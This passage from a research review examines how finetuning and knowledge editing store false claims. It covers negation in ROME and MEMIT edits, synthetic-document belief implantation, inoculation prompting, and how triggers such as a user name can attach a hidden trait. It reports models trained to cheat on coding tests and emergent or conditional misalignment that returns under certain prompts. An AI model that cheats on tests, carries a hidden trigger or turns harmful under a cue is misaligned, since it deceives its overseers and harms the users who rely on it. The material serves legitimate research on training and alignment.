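The best-known gap between reading and finetuning is the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues found and named it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), and Lampinen and colleagues used their celebrity data in the experiment described earlier. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that pretraining could not help. In one sentence, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When given the description first, a model finetuned on such sentences was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

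A straightforward reason is that no term in the loss measures how well the model predicts the name given the description. The name comes first in that sentence, so the model predicts it before the description has appeared, then predicts the description with the name already in context.

Experiments that change what the model must predict support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained partly to fill gaps using the text on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal test and Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but finetuning Llama with a modified objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept next-token prediction but trained models on each passage both forwards and with its words in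 reverse order, leaving names intact. Performance on reversal tasks improved greatly. Both methods make the model predict earlier parts of a sentence from later parts.

The reversal curse also shows how little the loss alone determines a model's behaviour. The loss has no term for a name given only its description, and none for an oven temperature given no warning. Yet finetuned models fail to produce the name and readily produce the false temperature. This is probably because they recall attributes from subjects, which works for a plain question about cakes but not for a reversed one. When the training data leave a behaviour open, it depends on how the model's memory is structured. Lampinen and colleagues suggest something similar for the reversals that finetuned models did get right. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another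 route from eagles to birds.

A disclaimer at the top of a document has the same ordering problem. The model predicts the warning before it reaches the claim about cakes, so training never rewards it for predicting "false" from the claim. It learns at most that documents of this kind begin with a warning. When a user later asks whether cakes really bake at 450°F, the model has to go from the claim to the warning, which it wasn't trained to do.

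Moving the warning to the end would put the claim in context when the model predicts the warning, but if every document ended with the same warning, the model could predict it without using the claim. This may be why Penman's labels, which appeared both before and after each document, had so little effect. To make the prediction depend on the claim, an experimenter could finetune a model on many invented claims and end each document with one of two notices, confirming half of the claims and rejecting the other half. The model could then predict the right notice only by learning which claims were false. Plain questions about the rejected claims would show whether that knowledge changes its answers.

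## What knowledge editing shows about negation and context

After ordinary finetuning, researchers have to work out where the model stored a claim. Knowledge editing, which changes one fact through a targeted change to the weights, avoids much of this difficulty because the researcher picks the matrix, the token and the new answer. It also allows a sharper test of the storage account. If a link between a subject and an attribute cannot represent a denial, an edit based on a sentence that denies a claim should leave the model asserting that claim.

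### How an edit works

Locate-then-edit methods choose a place in the model and solve for a weight change there. The best-known is ROME, by Meng and colleagues. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. For example, an editor might want a model to complete "The right oven temperature for a sponge cake is" with "450".

The edit uses the last token of the subject, here "cake", and one MLP layer, usually in the region that causal tracing highlights. Running the prompt gives the key k*, the vector that enters the layer's second matrix W at that token.

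The editor then needs a value to go with the key. With the weights unchanged, gradient descent searches for a vector z that makes the model answer 450 when z replaces the layer's normal output at "cake". It minimises

−log P_z(450 | prompt) + ω · D_KL( P(· | "sponge cake is a") ‖ P_z(· | "sponge cake is a") )

where P_z gives the model's probabilities with z in place and P gives its original ones. The second term, with weight ω, measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "sponge cake is a". It discourages vectors that change what the model takes a sponge cake to be. The best z becomes the value v*.

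Finally, the editor solves for a new matrix that maps k* to v* while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The solution is the rank-one update described earlier in the discussion of one-word subjects.

MEMIT extends this procedure to large batches of facts and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give an objective that covers most methods of this family. Let Δ be the weight change, let i run over the edited facts, and let j run over keys whose outputs should stay the same. In squared form, the methods minimise

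Σ_i ‖(W + Δ)k_i − v_i‖² + λ Σ_j ‖Δk_j‖²

AlphaEdit, a later method, replaces the second penalty with a stricter rule and allows only changes for which Δk_j is close to zero.

Framing has little influence on these steps. A negation after the subject can't change the key, so it can affect the edit only through the search for v*. Text before the subject can change the key, but ROME's averaging over random prefixes dilutes its effect. The objective also doesn't reward the model for giving a different answer when the negation is removed.

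### Editing with a denial

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. In one example, the original model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit's target is "English". They ran the edits with either this prompt or a version ending in "is not", then tested each edited model on both versions and counted how often its output exactly matched the target.

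The table gives the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The last column is the closest analogue of finetuning on a denial, because the model learns from a sentence that denies the claim and then receives a question without the denial. The objectives are also alike, since a model finetuned on "Cakes are not baked at 450°F" has to predict "450" after "not baked at", just as the edited model has to produce "English" after "is not". On Multi-CounterFact, the model produced the denied answer to the plain question 81.5% of the time, 83% as often as it did to the negated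 question. The other eight methods gave similar results there, between 75.6% and 86.4%. Darrieux's native language was not English, so the denial in the example is true, but an edit based on it tends to make the model say something false.

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which a small, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. Both procedures search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and both may find a shortcut unrelated to meaning. The researchers conclude that precise editing and a full grasp of meaning are conflicting goals.

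That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The search for v* used only one version of the prompt, so it did not penalise vectors that raise the score of "English" everywhere. An editor could add the other version to the search and penalise "English" there. The later layers can use the negation, so a vector at the subject might produce different answers in the two cases. Liu and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether the problem comes from editing at the subject's position or from the search objective.

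WikiCounterfact is an exception. After a positive edit, the nine methods produced the target in only 4.2–8.2% of negated tests on Llama. According to the paper's discussion, such errors are usually more common on this dataset, but its results for negated tests show the opposite. The exception is weaker for edits made with a denial. After these edits, MEMIT still produced the denied answer to the plain question in 43.6% of cases, 59% as often as it did to the negated question.

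It also shrinks under a looser measure, which counts an edit as successful whenever the target is more probable than the original answer. On that measure, MEMIT scores 80.3% on negated tests after positive edits and 94.6% on plain ones. After "is not", the edited model usually still gave "English" a higher probability than "French", but some other continuation was more probable than both.

### What the unedited model would have answered

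Liu and colleagues give no results for unedited models on the negation tests. Those results would matter most for positive edits followed by negated questions. An unedited model could correctly complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Yoon and colleagues, along with Zhou and colleagues, found that unedited models often answer negated questions as if the "not" were missing. Some of the 69.4% could therefore come from a general weakness with negation.

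The missing baseline matters less when a denial is followed by a plain question, because the unedited model should answer "French". Wang and colleagues did test an unedited model, GPT-J, on comparable statements. It gave the counterfactual target an average probability of 0.64%, and a higher probability than the true answer in 20.9% of cases. GPT-J is older than Llama-3-8B, but it seems very unlikely that the exact-match rate was already 81.5% before the edits.

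The strength of the edits is another reason for caution. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new answer an average probability of 99.4%. Before editing, the same model gave the true answers to questions about neighbouring subjects an average of only 6.2%. An edit writes a much stronger association than the model has for many ordinary facts. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer under negation more often when they were more confident in it, so part of the failure may come from the strength of the edit. Repeating the tests with edits tuned to make the new answer about as probable as an ordinary fact would show how much of the failure edit strength explains.

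The position of the denial also limits the analogy. In these tests, "not" always follows the subject, so it can't change the key. A denial that comes before the subject could change it, as in "It is false that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". The editing results therefore apply more directly to denials inside the claim's own sentence than to a disclaimer at the top of a document.

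### Producing an answer and judging it

In their second test, Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether a statement was true. They joined the prompt and the target into a sentence, such as one stating that Darrieux's native language is English, and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer with one word. All the edits in this test were positive.

After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-CounterFact, the model produced the target answer in 93.4% of cases but labeled the statement true in only 37.3%. On Llama-3-8B the drop was smaller, from 98.2% to 64.6%. Nearly every method scored lower on fact-checking than on producing the answer. EMMET was an exception on MQuAKE with Qwen, scoring 74.1% on fact-checking and 38.2% on producing the answer.

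The scoring rule probably exaggerates the drop. The researchers excluded statements that the model called true both before and after editing, to avoid crediting the edit with something the model already accepted. But they counted statements that the model called true before editing and false afterwards as failures. Statements that the unedited model accepted could therefore only lower the measured accuracy. How much they lowered it depends on how many there were.

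Even so, a large gap would be another reason not to attribute every sign of disbelief to a disclaimer. An edited model can complete a sentence with "English" and then reject that sentence, even though the edit contained no denial.

### Too much attention to the edited subject

An edit at the subject's last token can affect the answer only if later attention heads carry its result forward. Wang and colleagues found that these heads often carry too much of it. They edited single facts in GPT-J, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, and used 1,683 factual statements in their tests. The table shows how often the model still ranked the true answer above the edited one.

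| Model | A different subject ("The Louvre Museum is located in") | The edited subject, a different relation ("The color of Eiffel Tower is") | A different subject, after a sentence stating the edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4% | 79.7% | 62.0% |
| ROME | 79.5% | 11.9% | 30.4% |
| MEMIT | 82.5% | 17.4% | 30.6% |
| PMET | 81.5% | 27.7% | 39.8% |

Answers to questions about the Louvre barely changed when the prompt didn't mention the Eiffel Tower, the edited subject. When it did, the model often gave the edited answer to questions that answer didn't fit. For example, it might give the tower's colour as "New York". In that test, ROME raised the average probability of the edited answer to 48.4%, while the right answer had a probability of 3.3%.

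Wang and colleagues traced the error by copying internal outputs from the edited model into a run of the unedited one, six layers at a time. Their prompts stated the edited fact and then asked about a different subject. Editing had lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.26 percentage points in total. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers by up to 3.74 points. The error starts in the edited MLP layer, and attention then carries it to the last token.

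The researchers also found that the more attention certain heads shifted to the last token of the edited subject, the more probable the wrong answer tended to be, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 in the two kinds of test. This is only a correlation, but an intervention supported the link. When the researchers restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54% in one test and by 90% in the other.

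This is evidence for the recall account, at least in edited models. The signal from the edited subject outweighs both the relation "colour" and the description of a different building, even though both are in the prompt. It may also outweigh a "not" or a disclaimer in the prompt, but the experiments measured neither, and a user's question about sponge cake usually contains no disclaimer.

### The old fact under the edit

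If attention to the subject determines the answer, the original fact may still be in the weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by trying to undo edits without knowing the original facts. Their example is an edit that changes Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton.

They trained a single binary mask to work for 3,000 different edits. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix, and multiplying the matrix by it sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training rewarded making each original answer more probable than the edited one, and penalised removing too many weights or changing the model's other predictions. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training, from the same ten relations.

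They did this for ROME and MEMIT in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. With the mask, they preferred it for 68–82% of the unseen edits, and their top prediction matched the original model's in 60–78% of cases. The masks removed 4.5–15.3% of the weights in the edited layer.

The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't contain the answers it brings back, and the rest of the model must still hold them. A ROME edit changes only one layer, so this fits the evidence from Hase and colleagues that many layers can contribute to the same fact.

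Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer added to the answer's score. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the edit sharply increased the contributions of attention layers 19 to 21. The contributions of MLP layers after the edited one were broadly similar for original and edited facts, except for a late rise that followed the one in attention. The mask removed both rises. When the researchers applied the mask while making new ROME edits, the success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits work through overattention, and that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them.

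The case for suppression is stronger than the case for overattention as a necessary mechanism. An attention layer can add more to an answer's score either by giving the subject more weight or by passing on a stronger signal from it with the same weight, and the score measurements don't separate the two. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's own contribution rose from 0.13 to 4.55, so a stronger signal is part of the explanation.

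A result from Wang and colleagues also counts against the stronger claim. They added a penalty to the editing procedure that kept the worst-affected heads' attention close to what it was before the edit. Across five models and five editing methods, scores on the two tests that mention the edited subject improved by up to 130.9% and 295.8%, while edit success fell by 0.19%. Edits can evidently succeed without most of the excess attention weight. The shared mask may work mainly by weakening the signal that the edited layer writes.

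The same may be true of finetuned models, but this is unproven. A model that answers 450°F might still retain the 350°F it learned in pretraining, much as the inverse-cube model seems to have retained the true law of gravity.

### Implied facts

Editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If a model is edited to say that the capital of France is Lyon, it should also say that the French parliament meets there. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and locate-then-edit methods are known to miss them. Holmov and colleagues' explanation is that the edit suppresses the original fact but leaves it in the model, where a different kind of question can still retrieve it.

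Slocum and colleagues ran a kind of ripple test on the cake claim and others like it, comparing AlphaEdit with SDF in Llama 3.3 70B. One set of tasks used the claim in practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven. Another covered a consequence of the claim without mentioning it, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs. A third required rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how long they last. SDF models usually gave answers that fitted the false world, except on egregious claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, and often picked up one aspect or consequence of the false story without connecting it to the rest.

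The comparison was somewhat uneven because AlphaEdit was designed for short facts. The researchers had to split each several-paragraph description into single-sentence claims and rewrite each claim as a subject with an old and a new object, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". Some claims fitted this format badly, including one about the exact margin of a vote on an abortion amendment in Kansas. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently improve results, so a shortage of data is probably not the main reason for the failure.

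While adapting the method, Slocum and colleagues noticed that long sentences made the edits worse. They point out that the vector at the subject's last token contains information about the whole sentence up to that point, so when a lot of text precedes the subject, the edit becomes tied to that text too. They inferred this from trying different prompts and did not measure the keys. If they are right, context can make up a substantial share of the key, and a disclaimer shortly before the subject might do the same. The opposite would have to be true for the storage account to hold, so it becomes more important to measure the key directly.

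### Small updates and where they go

Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in ten passes using rank-1 adapters, so AlphaEdit's poor results are unlikely to be because a targeted edit is too small a change to implant a belief. A rank-1 adapter adds a multiple of b aᵀ to each matrix it modifies, where a and b are vectors. ROME's update has the same form, with a derived from the subject's key and b from the change in value.

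ROME changes one matrix and computes the vector *a* from a single subject, while finetuning can make a rank-1 change in many matrices and learn both vectors from the documents. Training also took much longer, since one pass over the synthetic documents takes 5,000 steps at the researchers' usual batch size, and ten passes take 50,000. The directions that training finds and the number of places it can use in the model seem to matter more than the number of directions in each matrix.

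The analogy between editing and finetuning therefore depends on where each stores a claim. ROME stores it at the subject by design. If finetuning also stored claims only there, a denial later in the sentence could not affect the key, and the results of Liu and colleagues would apply to finetuning almost directly.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found that finetuned facts also reside elsewhere. They finetuned OLMo-7b, an open model, on invented facts and tested implications that required a second fact from pretraining. There were two datasets, which differ in where the new fact comes in the chain of reasoning:

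| Training fact | Test question | Fact recalled first | Fact recalled second |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe lives in Tokyo | The language spoken in John Doe's city | New: John Doe → Tokyo | Known: Tokyo → Japanese |
| The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | The mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple | Known: Sensoji → Tokyo | New: Tokyo → John Doe |

The model improved on both kinds of question, although it had trained only on the facts. To locate the new information, the researchers asked how much each component's finetuned weights would help if everything else in the model stayed as it was before. For a component C, with original weights W_C and finetuned weights W′_C, they defined an informative score

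I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

where R measures how well the model does on the question, for example the log-probability of the right answer. Testing every component separately is slow, so they used a linear approximation of this score.

For questions about John Doe's city, the high scores were in the early and middle MLP layers at the tokens of the name, roughly where ROME makes its edits. For questions about the temple, they were in the late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt. Feng and colleagues confirmed the split by restricting which layers could change. Finetuning only the early layers let the model generalize to the questions about the city but not to those about the temple, and finetuning only the late layers did the reverse.

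This gives a more specific reason for missing ripple effects. The question about the temple never mentions Tokyo, so the model has to work out the city. By then, it has passed the early layers where an edit to "Tokyo" would be stored. Ordinary finetuning can also write the fact into the late layers, where the model can still use it after working out the city. Feng and colleagues argue that this redundancy is an obstacle for editing methods that target one location. Their result came from synthetic facts, and the model generalised reliably only at certain learning rates.

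### Retrieval at the subject and at the last token

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They kept two copies of a model, one finetuned and one not, and switched between them from token to token. For example, the finetuned weights might process an actor's name while the original weights process the rest of the sentence. Unlike methods that replace a vector inside the model, switching weights preserves what earlier layers have computed.

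Their main dataset paired real actors with invented films. It contained 1,000 sets of facts, each written as five short article-style texts and five questions with answers. The researchers finetuned versions of Gemma, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia on it, then tested whether the correct co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Using the finetuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly restored the performance of the fully finetuned model. Using them everywhere except those two places brought accuracy close to zero. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. A model could retrieve the new fact at the last token even when the original weights had processed the actor's name without adding anything new to it. This retrieval at the last token was strong in Gemma and Llama and much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

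The researchers found a similar pattern when they overwrote existing knowledge by shuffling the casts of real films. This test is closer to the cake claim, which also has to displace something the model already knows. A smaller test used 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after Gemma, each with five rephrasings. Together, the same two places again accounted for nearly all of the finetuned performance, although each was weaker by itself.

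Nief and colleagues also separated learning a fact from learning the type of task. They trained one copy of a model on the facts and another on sentences of the same form without those facts. At the last token, the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to could come from the second copy with little loss. The specific facts depended on the attention output matrix and on the MLP layers near the end of the model.

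The last-token route weakens the analogy between finetuning and editing, because framing can make up a larger share of the key at the last token than at the subject. Finetuning therefore has a way to store a claim together with its framing that ROME and MEMIT lack. But none of these experiments used disclaimers or negated training sentences, so they don't show whether finetuning stores claims this way.

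Weight grafting could help settle this. A researcher could finetune one copy of a model on cake documents with disclaimers and another on the same documents without them, then ask both a plain question about sponge cake. The finetuned weights would process only the word "cake" or only the last token, and the original weights would do the rest. If the disclaimers made the claim harder to retrieve at the last token but not at "cake", most of the loss of framing would come from the copy of the claim stored at the subject. Finetuning that leaves the early layers unchanged might then preserve more of the framing, but it would probably also lose some of the implications that depend on those layers, as it did for the facts about John Doe's city.

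## Training conditions under which the framing takes hold

Some changes to training keep a model from adopting a claim, or tie the claim to the context in which the model learned it. Their successes and failures help test the storage, loss and recall accounts. Researchers have tried only one of the changes described here, the instruction to pretend, on false claims in text that calls them false. They tested most of the others on behaviours such as answering in Spanish or cheating on coding tests, so it is a prediction that those changes would help preserve framing.

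### Pretending that the claim is true

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats whose system prompt described the false world and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model believed none of the claims, however plausible. Training on documents with a similar preamble eliminated belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on Context Comparison, but the model still believed more plausible claims.

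Either training updated a role that the model was playing, as Slocum and colleagues think, or contextual shadowing left little for training to change.

Another of their experiments supports the premise of the shadowing explanation. They prompted a model to pretend, without finetuning it, and it scored well for belief on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. If a model already gives such replies when told to pretend, it has little to learn from more examples.

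But shadowing doesn't easily explain the document results. The long warning preamble and the preamble with an instruction to pretend both summarised the false world, which revealed the claims in advance, yet only the second had an effect beyond egregious claims. The instruction may have put the model into a role. It may also have made the article more predictable than a warning would, because an article that follows a warning could refute the claim, while one that follows an instruction to pretend will probably assert it.

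A simple test could distinguish the two explanations. After training, a researcher would tell the model to pretend as before, leave out the description of the false world, and ask how hot the oven should be. If the model had stored the claim as part of a role, it should answer 450°F. If training had changed little, it should answer 350°F or ask what to pretend. The test would also help show whether a user who started a role-playing game might bring the false claim back.

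The method also requires developers to know which content is false and write that into the prompt, which is easy when they are implanting a claim on purpose but hard with text collected from the web.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

The instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting, which two groups developed at the same time. This method is for training data that show an unwanted trait alongside a useful one. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, finetunes the model, and then removes the instruction. The model then shows the trait much less than if it had been trained on the same data without the instruction.

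Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example carried the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. In another run, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones carried the prompt; that model later answered in French.

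Tan and colleagues attribute this to the prompt making Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on training to change how the model behaves in general. Consistent with this, prompts that didn't describe the unwanted trait failed to prevent it, even when they were worded much like a successful prompt. The researchers also tracked the log-probabilities of test responses under a neutral prompt while training a smaller model. When the training data included the Spanish prompt, capitalised English responses soon became highly probable, while the probability of uncapitalised Spanish responses levelled off early.

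Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea across many prompts in a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, then how well it prevented that behaviour when used in training. The correlation between the two measures was 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases.

The case with the 0.90 correlation is the closest to a false claim. Wichers and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews on data where every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, then reversed the pattern at test time. A model trained with a prompt stating that ambiance reviews score higher relied on the pattern much less, and the best such prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that made the same statement about food or shoe size worked much worse.

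By this reasoning, a generic disclaimer inoculates poorly because it doesn't make the model expect the claim. The prefix "In this document, cakes bake at 450°F" would make "450" likely, but a warning that the document is false does not. The long warning preamble stated the claim and still failed for plausible claims, perhaps because the loss also covered the preamble.

Some results don't fit an explanation based only on surprise. Before training, none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model write code that cheated on its tests, yet the same prompts reduced cheating after training. In another model, a worked example of cheating produced no cheating but was still an effective inoculation. Three prompts that produced a lot of flattery did little to prevent it. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning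 with "Respond".

These exceptions may partly reflect a coarse measure. A prompt could raise the probability of cheating from one in a million to one in ten thousand without any cheating appearing in the researchers' samples. Comparing the log-probability of the training responses with and without each prompt would better test the surprise explanation.

Inoculation also has limits that matter for finetuning on documents. The developer must know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that inoculation protects less as training gets longer. It also made two of the six models they tested more likely to produce the behaviour when a user asked for it.

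### What remains behind the prompt

An inoculated model can still show the trait in some contexts. Tan and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful in unrelated areas. Inoculation nearly eliminated the wider harm under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You write secure code" brought some of it back, even though the models had learned to write insecure code.

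In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with three datasets, one of which consisted of obvious lies. The inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt of similar form, or one with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own responses generally reduced the problem, as did including its reasoning, but neither eliminated it.

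Similar wording only partly explains why a prompt can bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the internal states they produce in the finetuned model just before it responds. The more closely these states resembled those from the inoculated training context, the more the trait returned, and this similarity predicted the return better than measures based on the prompts' text. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it fits the associative-memory model, in which recall depends on how much the new key overlaps with the one used in training.

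These results favour a version of the role-play explanation, since they suggest that training stores some of the trait in the weights and the context determines whether it appears. A model trained to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F might therefore pass an ordinary test but still give the false figure when a prompt resembles the training prompt.

Whether that would count as a failure depends on the framing. If the claim came from a novel, the model should recall it when a user mentions the novel and ignore it otherwise. If the text denied the claim, the model should never assert it, even when a user pastes in a warning about baking misinformation before asking a question.

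### Tags left out of the loss

The masked tag in the standard SDF recipe reduced unprompted mentions of the claim without removing belief in it. The tag doesn't indicate whether the claim is true, so there was no reason to expect it to weaken belief.

When Slocum and colleagues included the tag in the loss instead of masking it, belief fell, especially on Context Comparison and on questions about the claim's consequences. The loss account doesn't obviously predict this, because a model should soon memorise such a short tag and learn almost nothing more from it.

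Sutradhar and Roger used a masked tag that states the claim itself. They wanted a single model to believe any fact placed in the tag, so they put each document's fact in a system block before the document and trained only on the document. They chose the learning rate to make belief depend on the tag. With the fact in the tag, all three rates they tried produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. The table shows the results without the tag.

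| Learning rate | Belief without the tag |
|---|---|
| 0.00006 | Stayed at the original model's level |
| 0.00012 | Rose |
| 0.00024 | Rose |

At the lowest learning rate, a model could train on documents asserting a false fact without adopting it in general. Contextual shadowing would explain this, since the tag already states the claim. The learning rate multiplies whatever gradient remains, so a high enough rate could still store the claim.

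Two other features of the method may have helped. The training mix in the main runs included ordinary requests with no tag, answered by the original model, which showed the finetuned model how to behave without the tag. The method also uses only about 500 documents per fact, far fewer than Slocum and colleagues typically needed to instill belief in their runs.

A developer could adapt this to framing by putting each document's false claims in a masked preamble and training at a low learning rate. Nobody has reported testing this with disclaimers. The developer would have to extract the false claims from every document, and a preamble that also summarised the true content would probably weaken the model's learning of that content too. The model might also learn to treat the preamble as true. After training on 10,000 facts, Sutradhar and Roger's model answered 86% of simple questions as if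 an unfamiliar false fact in the tag were true, without citing the tag, compared with 9% for the original model.

### Teaching the model what a mark means

A disclaimer could also work if the model first learned what the disclaimer implied about the text after it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this on a small scale with their two random tags. In the first stage, the statements linking aliases to famous people and the questions about those aliases were in separate training examples, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by combining information from different examples.

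The model then made more use of new statements with the reliable tag. A difference in surprise doesn't explain this, because within each stage the training loss was essentially the same for statements with either tag. The researchers suggest that an update from a statement with the reliable tag may point in a direction that also improves answers to questions. They also consider that the model may store both kinds of statement but retrieve them selectively. On either view, the model can respond to framing when earlier data have made the framing informative.

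The details give some guidance on how to design such a mark:

- **Consistency.** The difference between the tags grew as each tag became a more reliable sign of whether its statements agreed with the answers.
- **Position.** The effect depended on the person's name coming last, after the tag and the alias. This fits the loss account, since a tag can affect the prediction of a name only if it comes first.
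- **Model size.** The effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which remains unexplained. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one. That would be enough for a disclaimer, which only has to make the model discount what follows. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model no longer did better with the new tag than with the reliable one.

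The null result for credibility in SDF is compatible with these findings, since the SDF documents gave no evidence about which institutions were accurate. To teach a model that a disclaimer marks unreliable claims, a developer could first train it on many claims, attaching the disclaimer only to those that other training documents contradict. The developer could then test whether the model discounts new claims with the same disclaimer. The initial training would require many claims of known accuracy, and a trusted mark could be abused. When one tag was highly reliable, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model absorbed the occasional false statements with that tag more than true statements with the other tag.

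A newer experiment tried to teach a model what a mark means by describing it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave harmfully in a "quarantine" context, marked by the token, and behave normally elsewhere. They then finetuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

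With the most varied set of documents, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that was finetuned with the same prompts but hadn't seen the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The prompt's wording therefore had little effect until earlier training gave it a meaning. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they taught a model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

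However, O'Brien and colleagues' method was unreliable. The benefit didn't carry over robustly to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in finetuning brought harmful behaviour back even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice more and needed no special documents. Slocum and colleagues tried teaching a model about SDF beforehand, but this didn't help, perhaps because their text described the technique without showing a model confining what it learned to one context.

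### Adding contrasting examples

When a disclaimer appears on every document about cakes, the data don't show whether the false figure "450" is associated with cakes or with the disclaimer. Documents about cakes that contain neither the disclaimer nor the figure would settle this. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied how such contrasting data affect what a model learns.

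In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words, and a copy of the model finetuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the finetuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from the training prompts.

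Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task (continuing number lists) and one for the trigger ("Michael"). Let n_p be the number of examples with the trigger and n_c the number of contrasting examples. The constants a and c represent resistance to changing what the model associates with the task and the trigger, and a is much smaller because the task is the larger feature. If the contrasting examples match the others perfectly apart from the trigger and the trait, the share of the trait that attaches to the trigger is

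L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Solving the same model for the share that attaches to the task gives

T = 1 / (1 + (a + n_c)/n_p + (a + n_c)/c)

In the cake case, the subject corresponds to the task and the disclaimer to the trigger. A plain question about cakes contains the subject but no disclaimer, so belief depends on T. The table uses 5,000 documents with disclaimers and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

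| Contrasting documents | Attached to the disclaimer (L) | Attached to the subject (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 96% |
| 500 | 25% | 68% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1% |

Contrasting data made the German trait appear because the test prompts contained the trigger but not the task. In the cake example, the same shift should stop the model from giving the false answer to plain questions, which agrees with the worked memory example.

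The contrasting examples have to closely resemble the examples they contrast with. In an experiment on misalignment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the matched contrasting examples with general collections of instructions, coding tasks or mathematics problems. The rate of misaligned answers under the trigger fell from 15.7% to between 6.0% and 9.7%, compared with 6.7% when there were no contrasting examples. The random web pages in the SDF recipe probably differ too much from the synthetic articles to provide much contrast.

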